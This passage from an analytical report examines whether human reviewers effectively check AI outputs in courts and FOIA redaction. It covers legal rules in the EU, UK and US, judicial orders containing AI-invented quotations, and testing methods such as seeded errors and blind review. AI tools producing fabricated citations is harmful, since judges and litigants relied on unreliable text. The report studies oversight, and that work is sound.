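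These duties address reviewers' power and knowledge fairly well, but not their attention. A reviewer may know about automation bias and still approve a suggestion without reading the page. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the awareness duty is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen but cannot control how many pages a manager expects a reviewer to finish each week.

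Article 14 is more concrete about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. It requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police and border control. If each person missed 21% of false matches, as Edakoth's volunteers did at the strictest setting, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only about 4%. But two faces similar enough to fool one person will often fool another, so the real figure would be higher.

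The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Read literally, the article would not apply if an official approved the decision with one click. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The same reasoning might apply to an office whose staff almost always follow a software recommendation. But a high rate of agreement doesn't show whether staff are checking the recommendations, because the software may usually be right.

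The UK has replaced its version of Article 22 through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not fully define the phrase, but a minister can specify what counts. Its rule for the intelligence services is much weaker, because the restrictions on automation do not apply if the process includes an opportunity for a person to accept, reject or influence the decision.

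The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has drafted a stricter reading of the general test. Its *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), on automated decision-making (ADM), calls for a trained person who considers the relevant information and has the authority to change the outcome. That person must be involved in every decision before it takes effect, not just in occasional spot checks, and the organisation should keep a record of what they did.

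This standard is hard to meet for a large batch. A reviewer with ten hours and 36,000 suggestions could spend one second on each, which is too short to consider anything. Spending five minutes on each of 120 suggestions might reveal where the software goes wrong, but it would leave the other 35,880 decisions with no human involvement. To comply, the organisation has to hire more reviewers or treat the decisions as automated.

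Organisations can now more easily treat these decisions as automated. The new Act generally bans significant decisions made solely by automated means only when they use sensitive data, such as health records, and it allows exceptions even then. Public Law Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* objected that this removes people's existing right in all other cases. For most other decisions, an organisation can automate if it informs people and lets them comment, contest the outcome and ask for human intervention. This protection is weaker, but it also gives organisations less reason to employ someone just to click "approve".

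Organisations may not recognise that their decisions are automated. In its *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the ICO notes that many label their systems "decision support", and infers from this that people remain involved. It also cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs. But when the ICO looked at recruitment tools that employers described as decision support, it often found no meaningful human involvement, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. The label and the survey answers are therefore poor evidence of what reviewers do.

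The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued its current memo on federal agencies' use of AI in April 2025. It requires minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI. According to Mondaq's *Watch What the Federal Government Does, Not What It Says*, these include testing before use, continued monitoring, training and assessment of the people who use the system, and human oversight in proportion to the risk. Agencies must stop or pause high-impact systems that do not comply, according to the National Law Review, but they can grant waivers if they disclose them. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace this approach to a decade of advocacy that also produced the Biden administration's memo, so the basic requirements have survived a change of administration.

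Of these rules, the duty to assess users comes closest to testing the reviewer. It could lead an agency to measure how many wrong suggestions its analysts catch, but the agency might instead try to satisfy it with a quiz at the end of a training course.

### Which decisions the rules cover

| Rule | When it applies | Courts | Freedom of information redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, including courts; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Yes, for tools that help judges interpret facts or apply law | Not a listed use |
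| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Since May 2018 | Yes, outside criminal cases | Uncertain |
| UK "meaningful human involvement" test | Fully in force since 5 February 2026 | Yes, but the ICO does not supervise courts' judicial work | Uncertain |
| US OMB memo | Since April 2025, with a year to document compliance | No | Only for tools classified as high-impact |

The EU dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and reflect the postponement agreed in 2026. Some high-risk systems used by public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*.

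The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of how the AI Act applies to courts. A system that drafts decisions in small claims or orders for payment is high-risk, but one that only searches the evidence and points to the relevant passage is not. The Default Assistant in Los Angeles does both kinds of work. In Europe, its "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" verdict would probably make it high-risk, while a version that displayed only the quotes might not be. The incentive to leave out the verdict is sensible if quotes alone cause less over-reliance, as Jain's fact-checking experiment suggested.

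The Commission also puts anonymising court documents outside the high-risk category, because it regards this as administrative work that does not affect the judgment. Redacting personal information under a freedom of information law is a very similar task, and it is not among the eight high-risk areas in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025). But a missed name can do serious harm in either setting, even if it does not affect who wins a case.

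The data protection rules protect people from significant decisions about themselves, so they are a poor fit for redaction. Publishing someone's medical history could count as such a decision, but withholding a paragraph of policy advice from a requester probably would not. ML Strategies, a consulting firm, explains that high-impact AI under the US memo includes systems whose output serves as the basis for decisions relating to privacy. Software that determines whether a home address becomes public seems to qualify, but Homeland Security has not classified its planned redaction tool as high-impact.

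In the United States, the federal judiciary's interim guidance of July 2025 tells users to verify AI output independently and cautions against delegating core judicial functions to AI. Since late 2025, California has required courts that allow generative AI to adopt policies under which staff take reasonable steps to check that its output is accurate. Both leave the checking to the individual user.

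### Who answers for a FOIA redaction

The US FOIA has no rule about AI, but it makes the agency responsible for every withholding. The agency must identify an exemption and release whatever it can separate from the exempt material. It must also reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, unless another law forbids disclosure. A letter denying a request must give the name and title or position of each person responsible. The requester can appeal within the agency and then sue. In court, the agency has the burden of justifying its decision. The judge decides the matter afresh and may read the disputed pages in private.

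Some of this would still work if nobody at the agency had examined the passage. If the text is exempt, a judge can reach that conclusion whether a person or software proposed the redaction. Software can also draft the list of withheld passages and reasons that agencies usually give the court.

The agency's sworn statement is a bigger problem. Judges rarely read every disputed page and often rely on an official's declaration, which they presume the agency made in good faith. The official may base it on information from colleagues. Such declarations commonly state that staff reviewed the records line by line and released everything they could separate from the withheld text. If staff only approved a list of suggestions, nobody can truthfully swear to that. The judge might never find out, because the requester can't see the withheld text and is unlikely to know how the agency reviewed it.

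The internal appeal can fail for a similar reason. It is valuable because a second person reviews the decision. If that person uses the same software and accepts the same explanation, the requester has waited without getting an independent review.

None of these procedures protects the private citizen whose address the software missed. The citizen may be able to sue under the Privacy Act, but generally can't get damages without showing that the agency acted intentionally or wilfully. An analyst who trusted good software and overlooked one line would probably not meet that standard.

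### Two court orders issued without a proper check

Two US district judges issued orders in the summer of 2025 that show a signature is little proof that a judge has checked the text. In New Jersey, Julien Neals withdrew a decision in a shareholder lawsuit after a defence lawyer pointed out invented quotations and misdescribed cases. In Mississippi, Henry Wingate replaced an order that had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in public schools. The original named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law.

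The judges explained what had happened in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley released that October. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, against the policies of his chambers and the law school. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public court filings. Both said the drafts had gone onto the public docket before their chambers' usual review.

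Neals replaced his spoken ban on using generative AI for research and drafting with a written one. Wingate required a second clerk to review every draft independently and told staff to attach printed copies of all cited cases. Wingate's changes are more useful against this kind of error because they make someone look at the sources whether or not a colleague admits to using AI.

By the judges' accounts, the drafts did not go through the check that should have caught the errors, so these cases provide no evidence that reviewers became less careful as the software improved. The parties noticed the mistakes. Lawyers on the losing side had a strong reason to look up the quotations, and they could read the whole order. A debtor who never responds to a lawsuit will not make those checks, and a FOIA requester cannot check the words under a redaction.

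### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasised the discretion of the person using the algorithm, and seven required that person's role to be "meaningful". He concluded that people mostly cannot perform the role that any of these policies gives them.

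Organizations can easily avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. Green argues that giving this person discretion does not solve the problem, because people are bad at knowing when to use it, and they accept wrong advice and reject good advice. Police in London, for instance, judged face recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

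The policies that call for "meaningful" oversight require that the reviewer can override the system, understands it and does not depend on it. Green replies that most officials can already override these systems, usually with bad results. Explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

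His second criticism is that requiring a human decision can do harm. If legislators believe that a person will catch a tool's errors, they may approve a tool they would otherwise reject. When the tool fails, managers and suppliers can blame the person. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false face recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Investigators should have checked the match, but they had not chosen the software.

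Green also finds a contradiction in *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and in that case the judge's freedom to ignore it is not enough to justify its use.

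Much of this concerns poor software, but the automation paradox arises when software is good. Green would improve or stop using a tool that is often wrong, and reviewers may stop checking one that is almost always right. That leaves only a narrow role for a general-purpose human check.

Green's evidence fits some tasks better than others. Many of his examples are predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, where nobody can look up the answer. He writes that evaluating an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. In Los Angeles, however, confirming a payment date from a highlighted quote was easier than finding it. Green also cites a child welfare study in which staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. His survey is therefore a strong reason to doubt that oversight works by default, but not a reason to assume that it fails everywhere.

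### Evidence before adoption

Green wants the agency to justify using the algorithm and human reviewer together before it relies on them for high-stakes decisions. He would not remove the reviewer and leave the algorithm to decide.

First, the agency would have to show in writing that the tool is suitable. Green would ban some uses, including face recognition by police, however accurate the technology became. For others, he asks how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A reliable tool could largely take over a decision that needs little discretion. If the decision needs a lot, or the tool is unreliable, people should decide without it unless rigorous research shows that it helps them. In redaction, this might allow well-tested software to remove phone numbers mostly by itself, but an agency would need evidence from its own analysts before letting software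 mark deliberative passages.

The agency would also have to test people and software together. Green suggests starting with quick laboratory experiments with members of the public, then testing the staff who would use the tool, and monitoring them after adoption. He would presume oversight ineffective until the agency proved otherwise. In 2022 he found no policy that required such tests before use. Testing the software's accuracy alone is not enough, since the Glasgow students made 33 errors using a classifier that made none.

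Finally, the agency would publish its evidence and seek approval. A city department might need a city council vote, as departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, do for surveillance technology. A federal agency could publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to them, as it does when making a regulation. This would move responsibility from the analyst who missed a line to the officials who decided that one analyst could check 13,000 pages.

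### Three objections

Human-only review also fails, as it did when the Los Angeles court rejected none of six requests that the law barred. Green would keep human decisions as the default in doubtful cases, but he does not ask for the same proof that they work. An algorithm should be compared with what the agency does now. Green's test partly does this, since one requirement is that the algorithm improve human decisions. But he also asks for evidence that people can oversee it, and a tool can meet one requirement and fail the other. The Los Angeles assistant greatly reduced the students' errors even though their own checking added little. It would be a mistake to reject such a tool for that reason, but the court should not present the students' review as the main safeguard.

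Proof also costs money. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that traditional compliance tests are poorly suited to effective oversight. A checklist can confirm that an override button exists, but finding out whether people use it well takes an experiment. The Los Angeles trial gives a rough idea of the work involved. Its students spent at most 220 hours in total on training and reviews, about a tenth of the roughly 2,000 hours the court's staff spend on these requests each year. Repeating the trial would take about as long, plus the time needed to design it and establish the right answers. A large court or department can afford this. A small council with a few hundred requests a year probably can't, and would need a central body to run the tests.

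Trial results also go out of date as models improve. If every upgrade needed a new trial and a public vote, offices would have to keep using old software, which might make more errors. A short repeat test after each upgrade, with a full review only for a new use, would be more practical than Green's procedure.

The most serious objection to requiring proof is that people suffer while an agency gathers evidence. If 4% of 30,000 default judgments a year should never have happened, as the Stanford audit suggests, a month's delay means about 100 more of them. But the court could prevent most of these without waiting for AI, since students with a checklist and more time caught nearly as many without the assistant as with it. Delay is harder to defend for the unopened White House emails, where an agency could begin with low-risk records and publish its error rates as it went. For ordinary requests,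 requiring the evidence first is reasonable.

### How little evaluation is public

Current practice is far from Green's proposal. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), a review for the Nuffield Foundation, a British research charity, identified 45 AI tools in use or development in UK administrative, civil and family justice. Only a small minority had a publicly available evaluation. Others may have passed internal tests, but outsiders cannot check the methods or learn from the failures.

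The published evaluations mostly measured how well a tool performed a narrow task, or asked staff how much time they had saved and whether they liked the output. Sargeant found no study of what happened to people whose cases went through an AI-assisted process in the UK. Policy and judicial guidance treat human oversight as the main safeguard, but no evaluation of a tool in use in the UK had examined whether that oversight was effective or sustainable. Judges and lawyers had raised concerns about over-reliance and lost skill, but nobody had tested whether those concerns were justified.

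Sargeant still sees a strong case for using AI in courts where backlogs are long and legal advice is scarce, and counts a faster system as a gain for the public. But adoption is already well ahead of the evidence. Judges in England and Wales have had access to Microsoft's Copilot Chat since April 2025. That September, a tax tribunal judge became the first there to confirm using it in a reported decision. He used it to summarise the parties' documents and said that the evaluation was entirely his own. The disclosure was useful, but the parties would need to see the summary to know whether it had left out one of their arguments.

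## Ways to make reviewers check, and to test whether they do

An agency can redesign the reviewer's task to make checking harder to skip, and measure how many errors its reviewers catch. Researchers have tested some of the redesigns, mostly outside law and with mixed results. The measurements use ordinary statistics, and a records office could start them with its current staff.

### Judging before seeing the advice

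In the best-studied redesign, reviewers record their own decision before the software shows its recommendation. This is meant to prevent anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they see and adjust it too little. Techniques that interrupt a quick, habitual decision are called cognitive forcing functions. They were first used in medicine and aviation, for example as checklists, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

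*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that forcing functions reduce automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do, but that three of them failed among 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) had already found that forcing functions helped people who enjoy such thinking more than those who don't. The technique may therefore be least helpful for the reviewers most inclined to approve the AI's output without checking it.

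Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, used simulated criminal cases to test whether people judge more accurately before or after seeing an AI's advice. They asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements in three cases and rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system also gave a rating, which matched the evidence in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third. In the third case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's rating were right, compared with 37% of those who judged after seeing it.

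The people who had judged first then saw the wrong rating and had to confirm or change their answer. Only 43% then gave the right answer, against 34% of those who had seen the rating from the start, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the benefit of judging first was lost as soon as people saw the advice. Good advice helped, however. Of the people who saw it first, 63% got both of the other cases right, compared with 35% of those who judged without it.

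A first judgment may therefore be more useful as a record than as a mental exercise. At least 17 of the 74 people who judged first went from a right answer to a wrong one. If a redaction tool stored an analyst's answers from before and after seeing the software's suggestion, a second analyst could review every passage where the two answers differed. The record also makes over-reliance measurable. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that researchers can tell whether someone relied on advice only if the person's first answer differed from it.

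In a records office, the analyst would mark up a page by hand before seeing the software's boxes. Doing this for every page would eliminate the time savings, but doing it for a random 5% of HHS's 13,089-page test batch would add about 44 hours, or about a tenth, to the estimated 459 hours for checking the software's version.

An analyst in a hurry can defeat the method by marking nothing and waiting for the boxes. The method may also make analysts who take it seriously too attached to their first answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 decisions in which 27 people's first answers differed from an AI's. The more confident people were in their first answer, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's, even after the researchers allowed for whether the AI was right. People also tend to find the most effective forcing functions the most frustrating.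 *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing functions made automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians.

### Reasons for accepting, and limits on bulk approval

If reviewers have to justify only their overrides, accepting is easier than overriding. Asking for a reason either way removes that imbalance, and forcing functions that do so have reduced over-reliance in some experiments. But at ten seconds per reason, explaining all 148,813 redactions in the HHS batch would take 413 hours and nearly double the checking time. Choosing reasons from a menu would be faster, but picking "personal privacy" a thousand times requires hardly more thought than pressing the space bar each time.

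Mitchell and colleagues suggest reserving such questions for high-stakes moments and asking, for instance, what assumption an approval rests on. For a deliberative passage, the tool could prompt the analyst to state which decision the memo preceded and when the agency made it. An analyst can't answer that from the highlighted sentence alone. The method doesn't cover text that the software left unmarked, because the analyst has no suggestion to explain. A tool could partly address this by prompting the analyst, on a sample of pages without boxes, to name the private individuals mentioned.

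Researchers disagree about whether reviewers should be able to approve items in bulk. Mitchell and colleagues favour letting an AI agent finish a logical unit of work and present it for review as a whole, because people judge related actions better together. Naito (2026), in *The Supervision Paradox*, proposes that designers remove batch approval and make people review items one at a time. In redaction, a total ban would make reviewers waste hours approving copies of the same phone number, but with MITRE's "Redact All" button they can accept deliberative passages that nobody has read.

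The type of content is a better basis for deciding what reviewers can accept in bulk. In *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI*, Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues (2025) distinguish simple labels, such as the names of organisations, from complex ones, such as types of judicial reasoning. They consider some simple labels low-risk. Errors in complex labels matter more and are harder to detect. A redaction tool could let an analyst check one instance of a phone number or email address and then accept all identical copies, but disable bulk acceptance for Exemption 5. Names should be checked individually, because the same name can belong to an official in one email and a private citizen in another.

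### Sending the hard questions to people

Sending people the items on which the software is least confident, as many offices would naturally do, missed more than half of the AI's errors in Jain's fact-checking experiment. Legal difficulty is a useful second criterion for choosing what people review. Koenecke and colleagues point out that complex legal concepts may divide experts, span a whole document or depend on knowledge that the text does not contain. A model can therefore be very confident about a sentence without having the fact that determines whether that sentence is exempt.

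An office could write a rule in advance for which documents get a full reading. An experienced analyst would read all of any draft policy memo, letter from outside the executive branch or document that names an informant, whatever score the software gave it. Forms with a fixed layout would get a lighter check. This takes senior staff time, and it fails if the software sorts a difficult document into the group that gets the lighter check, so someone also has to read a random sample of that group.

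### Making oversight a tolerable job

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) treats oversight as a problem of work design, meaning how an organisation arranges people's tasks and responsibilities. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues ran four workshops with twelve people who had experience of grading in psychology or computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

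Most participants began by regrading every answer and comparing the results. They found this inefficient, and several felt frustrated, bored or useless. After reflection, they preferred to focus on unusual answers, scores of zero or full marks, and students whom the AI had narrowly failed. One participant who set out to keep students from failing because of an AI error had a better experience than the rest.

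The participants then designed their own screens. All four groups wanted to sort or group the answers, and two dropped the accept button for individual answers, leaving one button to finish the whole task. That design might suit an overseer looking for patterns in an AI's grading, but it would be a poor choice for redaction, where one unread page can expose an address and the instinct to go through everything is often correct. The workshops did not measure how many errors the participants caught, so they are evidence only of what overseers find bearable. The participants were also a small group with no experience of doing this work over months.

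Productivity targets can undo any of these designs. In the Glasgow experiment, students took about 1 minute 44 seconds to review a 500-word document when the classifier agreed with them and 2 minutes 40 seconds when it did not. A quota of 30 such documents an hour allows two minutes each, which is too little time for the documents on which reviewer and classifier disagree. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance, and *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) identifies misaligned incentives as a systematic source of over-reliance. The UK regulator's early advice, summarised in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), was that reviewers should be confident that nobody will penalise them for an override, but a quota penalises overrides even if nobody intends it to.

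Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted work. This is meant to keep skills from fading, but there is little evidence that rotation works. The Polish endoscopists were in effect rotating, since their clinics used AI on only some days, and their detection rate without AI still fell. Unaided practice probably needs feedback as well. An analyst could redact one file a week by hand and compare it with a colleague's version, which would also give the office a measure of unaided performance.

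### Planting errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that an office plants among the AI's recommendations to see whether reviewers catch it. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes planting such errors routinely and compares the practice to the fake scam emails that companies send their own staff. In redaction, the simplest way to seed an error is to alter correct suggestions, either by deleting a box so that a passage is missed or by adding one over text that should stay public.

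Suppose an office's reviewers miss 20 of 50 seeded errors. The estimated miss rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 54%. That is precise enough to show that the office has a problem, but the sample is too small to compare individual reviewers. If ten reviewers saw five errors each, one who missed two would also have an estimated miss rate of 40%, but with an interval of about 12% to 77%.

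The estimate applies to real errors only if the seeded errors are equally hard to spot. Edakoth's volunteers missed more than twice as large a share of false face matches at the strictest setting as at the most permissive. If an office's seeded errors were that much easier to spot than its software's real errors, the office would underestimate its miss rate by more than half. An office can draw realistic errors from past mistakes, but it only knows about the ones somebody caught, which tend to be easier to spot. Hunter and colleagues show that a language model can generate errors when instructed to mislead convincingly, but these may be harder to spot than ordinary errors, or different in other ways.

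Seeding also makes errors more common. If a file has 1,000 suggestions and ten are wrong, planting errors in 50 of the correct suggestions raises the error rate from 1% to 6%. Because of the prevalence effect, the test would probably make reviewers look better than they are in normal work. Evans and colleagues avoided this by spreading their added mammograms over nine months. One seed per 1,000 suggestions would barely change the error rate, but an office would need 50,000 suggestions to plant 50 seeds. Some offices might want the higher rate because it could keep reviewers alert, but the measured miss rate would apply only while they kept seeding that heavily.

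A seed left in a released file is a real error. If the office removes the box over someone's address and the analyst doesn't notice, the address becomes public. The tool should block release until it has corrected every seed, and a second person should compare the file with the list of seeds. Hunter and colleagues describe a trade-off between unannounced drills in live work, which are more realistic, and drills in a test environment, which are safer. For nuclear command, they would allow only drills in a test environment. A records office can take a middle course by slipping closed files from old requests into the queue and never releasing the results.

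The test can damage morale if staff feel that someone may trick them at any moment. They may also start rejecting good suggestions or turn to AI tools that nobody monitors. Hunter and colleagues recommend debriefing people after each drill and starting with a simple warning before moving to training. Reviewers can also learn from a debriefing how often the software is really wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations of a system among the possible remedies for automation bias.

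Sánchez describes an experiment of this kind, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The 30% error rate in the later suggestions was much higher than an ordinary office would see. A missed seeded error does not prove over-reliance, because the reviewer might have missed the same passage without software. To find out, the office has to give some reviewers the same pages without suggestions.

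### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another analyst judges a random sample without seeing the software's suggestions or the first analyst's decisions. This can find errors of any kind, while seeded errors test only for the mistakes that someone thought to plant.

Suppose the second analyst examines 300 randomly chosen redactions and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be about 1%. If the true rate is p, a random sample of n redactions has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of containing no errors. That chance is at least 5% for rates up to about 3/n, which is 1% when n is 300. The table applies this calculation to HHS's test batch.

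| Redactions sampled, none wrong | True error rate could be as high as | Wrong redactions among 148,813 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 4,400 |
| 300 | 1% | about 1,480 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 150 |

These limits assume that the second analyst catches every error. If the analyst misses 30% of errors, the 1% limit rises to about 1.4%. A random sample may also consist almost entirely of phone numbers, so an office should sample each exemption separately. The second analyst also has to read unredacted text to find wrongful releases.

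Experts often disagree about exemptions, so a difference between the two analysts is not always an error. A third person has to settle the disputed cases. The office should also decide beforehand what result would be unacceptable. In the *Human review* section of its audit guidance, the ICO, the UK regulator, expects organisations to document the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and tolerance.

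In the formula for errors left, N × e × m, seeding estimates the miss rate, m, and a second review estimates e × m, the share of items on which a software error survives. Suppose an office finds that reviewers miss 40% of seeds and that 0.4% of final decisions contain a surviving error. The software's own error rate, e, must then be about 1%. After an upgrade, reviewers miss 60% of seeds, but only 0.3% of decisions contain a surviving error. The weak claim is true of this office because reviewers miss a larger share of errors, but the strong claim is false because a smaller share of decisions contains a surviving error.

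The rise in the miss rate is much easier to confirm than the fall in surviving errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 40% to 60%, the office needs about 100 seeds before the upgrade and 100 after. To have the same chance of detecting a fall in surviving errors from 0.4% to 0.3%, it would need to recheck about 55,000 decisions before and 55,000 after. A single office can therefore find out whether its reviewers are checking less well, but several agencies may need to pool their samples to find out whether decisions have got worse, unless the change is large.

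### Monitoring time and overrides

Tools already record when analysts open a page and what they click, so monitoring takes little extra work. Mitchell and colleagues propose watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay constant, disagreement that declines over a long session, and reviewers who stop requesting more information when the stakes rise. The UK regulator advised in 2019 that risk reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the software and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output.

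These signals can sometimes prove that nobody checked, as when an analyst approves 2,000 redactions in ten minutes. They can't prove that someone did, because a page can stay open while nobody is reading it. A falling override rate may mean that reviewers are checking less or that the software has improved. Setting a target for overrides is risky because reviewers may override correct output, as the Glasgow students did when the predictions were perfect.

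Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers could reuse the data in performance reviews, and that people will adapt to whatever the office measures. It is safer to use the data to decide when to check an analyst's work more closely. For example, if an analyst's review time halves, the office can send their next few files for blind second review.

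### A second AI as checker

A second system could check the first without the boredom that affects human reviewers in long documents. Mitchell and colleagues suggest automated checks for properties that need no judgment, and "guardian agents" that would monitor for signs that a reviewer is failing. A simple program that searches the finished file for anything formatted like a phone number is useful and easy to run.

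A second language model may fail on the same passages as the first. Suppose a file contains 1,000 home addresses and the redaction software misses 20. Those 20 are probably unusual, perhaps because they are in a bad scan or an unfamiliar format. If a checker that finds 90% of ordinary addresses misses 80% of these, 16 remain. Only two would remain if its failures were unrelated to the first system's. Testing the checker on ordinary addresses would not reveal this problem, so the office has to test it on errors the first system actually made.

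A checker may also defer to the system it checks. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) examines whether a language model checking for software vulnerabilities relies too much on another tool's assurances. It also tests remedies borrowed from research on people, including having the model answer first. In redaction, the checker should likewise see the original page without the first system's boxes. Even then, its changes may not be improvements. The extra checkers that Larooij and Graus tried worsened slightly more labels than they improved.

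Reviewers may check even less carefully if they know two systems have approved a page. An office can limit this by using the second system to find disagreements for people to resolve and by not displaying "checked" on pages where the systems agree.

### Records, notice and appeals

Outsiders can test an agency's checks only if the agency keeps suitable records. In March 2026, Sunshine Week, an annual US campaign for open government, published Coyle's protocols for using AI under the US FOIA. For each search, the AI would have to record the method, the search terms and every record system it covered. It would redact a copy, leaving the original unchanged, and produce a Vaughn index, the list of withheld material and exemptions that agencies normally prepare for a court. People would have to be able to trace the process, find errors and correct them.

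The search records would be especially useful if a tool had wrongly tagged a document as irrelevant, because an appeals officer could start from the list of systems and search terms. The index is weaker evidence, because software that misapplies an exemption can justify the mistake in an entry that reads as well as a correct one, and the index will have no entry for an address the software failed to redact. The protocols call human oversight essential but set no standard for how many errors people must catch. An agency could make the records far more useful by adding what the software suggested, what the analyst decided and whether the analyst opened the page.

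The published summary of the protocols covers neither notice to requesters nor appeals. A decision letter could state that software proposed the redactions and whether a person read the full pages. This would help requesters judge whether to appeal. An online form could let them tick the redactions they doubted instead of writing a legal argument. The appeals officer should read the original page first, without the software's proposed redactions or reasons. In the UK, the ICO's guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* similarly says that when someone requests human review of an automated decision about them, the review cannot be tokenistic.

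Making appeals easier would lead to more appeals in agencies that already have backlogs. It would also show where the software withholds too much. However, the share of successful appeals would not measure the software's error rate, because requesters choose what to challenge.

### Who acts on the results

An analyst who misses half the seeded errors may have bad software, too many files or poor training, and cannot fix any of these alone. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into three layers. Real-time oversight corrects individual outputs, systemic oversight looks for patterns and changes the software or working conditions, and compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. In a records office, the analyst could handle the first, the head of the FOIA office the second and an outside inspector the third.

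Their framework includes a template for documenting who monitors what, and who may intervene and when. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two people shared formal responsibility for oversight, so each might leave the work to the other. An agency with two levels of FOIA review could easily have the same problem.

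Mitchell and colleagues focus on what an organisation should do, and list techniques that include seeded errors, enforced breaks and keeping oversight away from anyone who benefits from an approval. They argue for combining several, and note that audits, rotation and seeded errors still work when a reviewer's judgment has deteriorated. The two proposals complement each other, because seeded errors produce a miss rate and the layers determine who has to respond to it. But trying out a template and compiling a list do not show that either approach reduces errors, and nobody has yet tested the two together in a records office.

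### Automating openly, or using AI less

Some decisions may not merit a human check. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* accepts openly automating decisions, with legal safeguards, as an alternative to consistent human involvement. An agency that did this would disclose that software makes the routine decisions, audit the outcomes and publish the error rates. Analysts would not be blamed for errors that the agency had chosen to risk.

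This suits needless redactions much better than missed ones, because an audit after release comes too late to protect an exposed address. An agency could therefore let well-tested software place boxes over simple identifiers without approval and have analysts read the text it left unmarked. For the HHS batch, that would save up to 207 hours of approving boxes and keep the 252 hours of reading. The agency would still have to sample the boxes for excessive redaction and tell a court truthfully that software had applied them.

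Where errors would have serious consequences and no mechanical test can establish the right answer, Naito argues instead for limiting AI output to what people can properly review. People remain legally responsible, but their capacity to check is limited while AI output keeps growing, and adding approvals and checklists only increases their load. In Naito's view, repeated exposure to AI text also shifts reviewers' sense of what looks normal, so that even attentive reviewers find errors harder to notice. Naito proposes daily caps on cases per reviewer, compulsory rotation between types of task, and ceilings on how much of a process AI may handle.

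One of Naito's examples shows how harmful errors can increase even as the error rate falls. A drug regulator that reviews 1,000 applications a year and wrongly approves 0.1% of them lets through one harmful drug. If AI increases applications to 100,000 while cutting the error rate to 0.01%, ten get through. The example leaves out the good drugs among the extra 99,000 applications. Naito's more general conclusion, that expected losses grow without limit, holds only if output does too. Naito presents the argument as conditional and theoretical, and does not estimate how quickly reviewers deteriorate.

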